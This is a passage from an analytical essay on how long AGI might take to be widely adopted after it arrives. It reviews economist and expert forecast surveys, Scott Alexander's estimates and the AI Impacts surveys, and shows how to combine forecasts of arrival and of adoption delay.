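Capability and checkable output probably explain most of software's lead over other fields. Integration explains more of the gap between employees who save time and firms that earn more, and of the gap between large and small firms. Permission seems to have mattered least for the ordinary office use that makes up most of these statistics, but few systems can yet do a whole regulated job, so there has been little to forbid. Cost limits use at about a fifth of the organisations McKinsey surveyed, and the companies gaining most from AI reach that limit most often with coding agents, where their use is heaviest.

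### What systems short of AGI cannot settle

Nearly all of these data concern tools that help with parts of jobs, so slow uptake of these tools does not prove that uptake of AGI would be slow. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is about systems that do a whole job reliably, which have hardly existed outside a few narrow tasks.

Partial systems may be harder to adopt than complete ones. When a machine can do 70% of a job, the firm has to work out which 70%, assign the rest to someone, and have a person catch the mistakes. Redesigning the work in this way is slow. A system that did the whole job could take over the existing position, as Patel's immigrant engineer does. If this argument is right, delays after AGI would be shorter than those of 2026.

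The fast spread of chatbots may, however, overstate how easily AGI would be accepted. Most users chose to try AI and use it where mistakes do little harm, and workers have had little to resist because hardly any firms have cut staff over it. An AGI that threatened whole professions would meet opposition that chatbots have not. It would also have to take on the work that firms have so far kept from AI, where an error can lead to a lawsuit or a death.

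Kapoor and Narayanan claim that nobody could confirm AGI before it was in wide use, since no test can reproduce the mess of real workplaces. This is too strong, because a trial at 20 firms could show whether a system did a particular job as well and as cheaply as the staff who now do it, even though it would not reproduce every workplace. If the claim were true, it would also make their own reading as hard to confirm as Patel's. Nobody could show that a capable system was spreading slowly, because any delay might mean that the system was not capable.

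Such trials would measure the first factor in the formula, and the surveys already give some idea of the product. Suppose that in a randomised trial an AI system handled all the claims of some insurers for a year, with no more errors and no higher costs than at the others. If most comparable insurers adopted it within two or three years, that would be good evidence for Patel's reading. If the results were public and the law allowed it, but most insurers had not adopted it after several years, slow diffusion would be the better explanation. If the system did well on benchmarks but failed the trial, it would have lacked the necessary capability.

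Looking at new firms is a second way to test, without an experiment, whether AI can do the work. If it can and established firms are merely slow to adopt it, start-ups that use it should be taking their customers. If neither old nor new firms use AI for the work, although the rules permit it, it is more likely that AI is not good enough.

What happened in December 2025 could also happen in other fields. Bookkeeping would be a useful one to watch, because much of its output can be checked, but its records are messier than code and each firm keeps them differently. If a new model came out and bookkeepers' employers greatly increased their spending on AI within a few months, having changed nothing else, then the earlier delay would have been mostly because previous models weren't capable enough. If accountants instead agreed that the model could do the work, but firms still bought it only for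 drafting emails, Kapoor and Narayanan would have evidence for their view that they cannot get from today's statistics.

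## How forecasters estimate the time from AGI to wide use

Nobody can observe how long AGI takes to spread until a system can do whole jobs reliably, so any estimate is a forecast. Few forecasters estimate this delay directly. More predict how much the economy would change after AI became very capable, which gives some idea of how widely they expect people to use it.

### What economists expect after rapid progress

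Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups about the American economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The groups were 69 economists, 27 people who work on AI in industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they invited finished it. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the economists "leading" in its summary of the paper, which has the same title, but only two of them came from the researchers' pool of well-known economists.

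Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all paralegals, clerical workers and freelance software engineers, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

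The scenarios describe what AI can do and leave open how widely people use it. The researchers told respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integration could delay real use. They also told them to count an ability only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The rapid scenario therefore assumes that AI costs no more to run than a person's wage and makes no more errors than a person. In these forecasts, only difficult integration, distrust, a preference for people, or the law can slow adoption.

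The table gives each group's median forecasts for the rapid scenario. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Annual growth, 2025–29 | Annual growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 3.7% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
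| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 59.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 60.6% | 57.7% |

For comparison, growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and participation was 62.6% in January 2025. The forecasts for 2025–29 are of little use for judging the effects of AGI, since most of that period comes before the AI in the scenario would exist. The economists expect participation in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, a difference of about 11 million people in the labour force. They expect participation to fall even in the slow scenario, partly because the population is ageing.

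Economists most often cited uneven and delayed diffusion to explain why they expected very capable AI to raise growth so little. They compared AI with electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. The economists' forecasts rely on much the same historical cases as Kapoor and Narayanan's view, so they are not independent support for it. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

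### How much use the economists expect

The researchers also asked for forecasts of adoption, measured as the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI. That share was an estimated 3.35% in 2024. The table gives the economists' median forecasts.

| Year | Slow scenario | Moderate scenario | Rapid scenario | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
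| 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% |

If use in the rapid scenario grew by the same number of percentage points each year between 2030 and 2050, AI would be helping with half of all work hours by about 2044, some 14 years after the scenario's AI existed. This differs from Alexander's diffusion gap because AI can assist with an hour of work without doing most of it, so half of work hours would be an easier threshold to reach than half of jobs. But the forecast covers all work, including manual jobs, and AI would probably pass half of the hours in knowledge work sooner.

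The economists expect three times as much use in 2030 under the rapid scenario as under the slow one, although laws, firms and habits would have the same few years to change in both. They apparently think that better AI would speed up adoption, which Kapoor and Narayanan mostly deny. Superforecasters expect much less use than the economists do, only 33% of hours in 2050 under the rapid scenario.

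The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI researchers, economists and others. Sarma and colleagues report that the panel's median expert expected AI's effects on society by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". In February 2026, the panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger's respondents had, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

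### Whether the growth forecasts fit the scenario

Cunningham finds these forecasts hard to reconcile with the rapid scenario, which he considers close to his own definition of AGI. Economists expect the rapid scenario to add only about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth compared with the slow scenario, even though it describes AI in 2030, with another twenty years of progress to come before 2050.

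One defence of the economists is that AGI might either enrich the economy or wreck it, so their middle forecast falls in between. Cunningham replies that their pessimistic forecasts should then be lower in the rapid scenario, but they are higher. For 2025–29, the economists' median 10th-percentile forecast (the growth rate they thought 90% likely to be exceeded) was 1.0% all things considered and 1.2% in the rapid scenario. Their 90th-percentile forecast rose from 4.0% to 5.5%. So they expected the rapid scenario to be mostly good for growth, but only moderately so.

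Weak links could also explain modest growth, but only if firms used far less AI than they could. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' forecasts make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in their all-things-considered forecast. In the weak-link formula from earlier, with human work on each remaining task fixed, machines could add 25% to output by taking over a fifth of tasks and doing almost unlimited work on them, but the AI in the scenario can do most tasks. The economists also expect business and analytical jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, the same as now, even though AI would have been able to outperform every paralegal and clerk for two decades.

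Some respondents may not have taken the scenario literally. Those who departed from it usually assumed slower progress in robotics, according to their written reasons. Taken literally, the forecasts describe an economy in which AI helps with most work hours but replaces few people. That is possible if employers use AGI as hospitals now use radiology software, but respondents would have to expect this to last twenty years. Cunningham's objection therefore seems right about growth unless economists expect adoption to be both slow and shallow.

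### Whether experts disagree about AI or about its effects

In 2025, Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite using a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a set of forecasts by cause.

Each respondent gave a probability for the rapid scenario, and low, middle and high forecasts of growth for that scenario and overall. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each respondent's figures and worked out what growth those figures implied if progress were slow or moderate. They then calculated how much outcomes would vary if someone picked a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then an outcome from that forecaster's curve.

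The table shows where the variation comes from. The first column of figures is the paper's illustration with two invented forecasters. One gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth in it and 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth in it and 2.4% otherwise. The remaining columns are for the economists.

| Source of variation | Invented pair | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
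|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

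The two forecasters in the invented example disagree more about whether rapid progress will happen than about its effects. Among the economists, by contrast, disagreement about effects accounts for 16.1% of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3%. Both are small compared with the uncertainty of individual forecasters, who were unsure what would happen even in a given scenario.

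This result does not mean that economists agree about how fast AI will improve. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. The disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect the scenario to make little difference to growth. By the paper's formulas,

variation from disagreement about the scenario = variance of the forecasters' probabilities × (difference in expected growth between scenarios)²

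The published figures imply that the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and that they expect growth to be about 1 point higher in that scenario than otherwise. Their disagreement about probabilities therefore contributes 0.08² × 1², or 0.0064, to the total variance of 2.23, which is 0.3% of it. If they expected rapid progress to raise growth by 10 points, the same disagreement would contribute 0.64. This is more than the 0.36 that now comes from disagreement about effects, although that disagreement would probably grow too. The decomposition is therefore good evidence about people who expect modest effects, but it cannot show that Cunningham is wrong about a debate that includes people who expect enormous ones.

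The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about its effects. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, and the economists were most divided between these two. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of at most 16.8%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. A rough calculation suggests that combining the two accounts for only one or two of the 16 points for growth in 2030. The problem is larger for 2050, because an economist who expects AGI in 2035 and one who expects it in 2070 could both choose the slow scenario for 2030. The method would then treat the difference in their 2050 forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different levels of AI ability for the same scenario, but think the effect was small.

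*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, which published the study, and its results are closer to Cunningham's view. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work, but only 5% of American workers thought this about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two studies are compatible because Anthropic's staff and the public differ so much about what AI will be able to do that this could easily outweigh their other differences, whereas the economists were more alike.

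### Alexander's estimate of the delay

On Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that the diffusion gap between AGI and wide use would be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it would be shorter than ten. He gave no 75% figure because he expected other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

Alexander bases his estimate of ten years from AGI to wide use on the personal computer. He says that PCs took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, and that early AI has spread faster than the PC in nearly every way. He calls ten years a naive median, chosen partly to limit objections from economists. At work, however, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI had at first spread only about as fast as the PC. That would suggest a gap nearer 20 years, unless AGI could do much of its own integration.

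He also estimated the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. He gave a 25% chance of less than one year, 50% of less than four and 75% of less than ten. If the two delays were independent, and the probabilities were spread evenly between his figures, there would be about a two-in-three chance that superhuman AI arrived before the first AGI had finished spreading.

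The insurer in the earlier example might then be halfway through connecting an AGI to its records when a much better system came out. It could start again or use the new system to finish the job. It might also wait if it expected another improvement within a year. If most buyers waited, adoption would be slow, however good AGI was.

Alexander expects superhuman AI to speed up adoption, but he also thinks regulation could delay adoption for more than ten years. If the times from AGI to superhuman AI and from AGI to wide adoption were independent, his figures would imply a 37.5% chance (75% × 50%) that superhuman AI arrived within ten years of AGI but AI still did less than half of knowledge-work jobs at the end of that decade. The true figure is probably lower, because governments would have to keep restricting systems far better than the ones they first restricted, and those systems would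 help firms argue for permission and find ways around the rules.

Alexander's four-year median is uncertain. He supports it with chess and Go, in which machines took only a few years to go from beating professionals to beating everyone. A program can improve at these games by playing against itself because they have fixed rules and a clear winner. Law and management have neither, and Alexander accepts that progress beyond human level could be harder because there is less to learn from.

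### What the AI Impacts surveys measure

Surveys of AI researchers seem to give another estimate of the delay. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey described at the start, has asked the same two questions since 2016, one about every task ("high-level machine intelligence") and one about every occupation ("full automation of labour").

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey. AI Impacts published the most recent one in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the results of the most recent survey.

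| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | About 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption, so the difference is not a forecast of deployment time, although the summary by Sarma and colleagues implies that it is. The question about occupations, reproduced in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), defines full automation as the point when machines "could be built" to do every occupation. AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore aspects of a job where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury.

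An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should also be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 survey do not know why the difference is so large, and think that the definitions and wording may explain part of it.

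The earlier questions may have affected the answers. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents in 2023 estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them picture the hardest jobs more concretely than a question about "every task" would. Some may have thought about hospitals and licences despite the instruction, so the later date could include a little expected delay, but nobody can tell how much.

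Researchers' forecasts of when AGI will arrive shift by more than half a century when the question describes nearly the same event in other words. That shift is longer than most estimates of how long AGI would take to spread, so it is better evidence about forecasts of arrival than about adoption. The most recent survey also had a response rate of only 10%, probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, and took place a year before coding agents became useful to most programmers.

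### Adding a delay to an arrival date

Anyone who wants the date of wide use has to combine a forecast of when AGI arrives with a forecast of the delay. Adding the two medians is tempting. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so his medians add up to 2044. But medians do not generally add up in this way, and here the sum is too early, because both forecasts have long tails. The correct rule counts every way of reaching wide use by a given year Y:

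chance of wide use by Y = sum over each year t of (chance that AGI arrives in t) × (chance that the delay is no longer than Y − t)

A simplified version divides each forecast into four equally likely cases. For arrival, the cases are 2027, 2031, 2039 and 2055, one year from each quarter of the probability in Alexander's forecast. For the delay, his figures support two and six years for the first two cases. He does not say how long delays over ten years would last, so the other two cases, 15 and 30 years, are invented. If the delay does not depend on when AGI arrives, all 16 dates in the table are equally likely.

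| AGI arrives | 2-year delay | 6-year delay | 15-year delay | 30-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029 | 2033 | 2042 | 2057 |
| 2031 | 2033 | 2037 | 2046 | 2061 |
| 2039 | 2041 | 2045 | 2054 | 2069 |
| 2055 | 2057 | 2061 | 2070 | 2085 |

Eight of the 16 dates fall by 2046 and the other eight from 2054 onwards, so the median is about 2050, six years later than the 2044 given by adding the medians. Six of the 16 dates (37.5%) fall by 2044. Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s, which is close to the 2037 in the table. It comes much earlier than the median because he thinks a long delay is likely, but no particular long delay is as likely as a short one.

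The delay probably depends on when AGI arrives, but the relationship could go either way. If AI progresses quickly, AGI arrives early and soon becomes good at arranging its own adoption, so early arrival would go with a short delay. But if AGI arrives late, firms and governments will have had longer to adapt to weaker systems, which would shorten the delay for late arrivals instead. The next table compares these two extremes with the case where the delay doesn't depend on the arrival date.

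| Chance of wide use by | Early arrival, short delay | Independent | Early arrival, long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 25% | 19% | 0% |
| 2040 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 75% | 69% | 100% |

All three columns use the same forecasts of arrival and delay, but the chance of wide use by 2040 ranges from zero to 50%. Alexander does not say how his two forecasts are related, though his belief that superhuman AI would speed up adoption suggests something between the first two columns.

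The two forecasts also have to refer to the same milestone. Alexander's ten-year delay starts when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but the 2042 date in the latest AI Impacts survey is for machines that beat people at every task, including physical ones. Adding ten years to 2042 would give 2052. If AI reached Alexander's milestone in 2035 and the survey's in 2042, the ten years would end in 2045.
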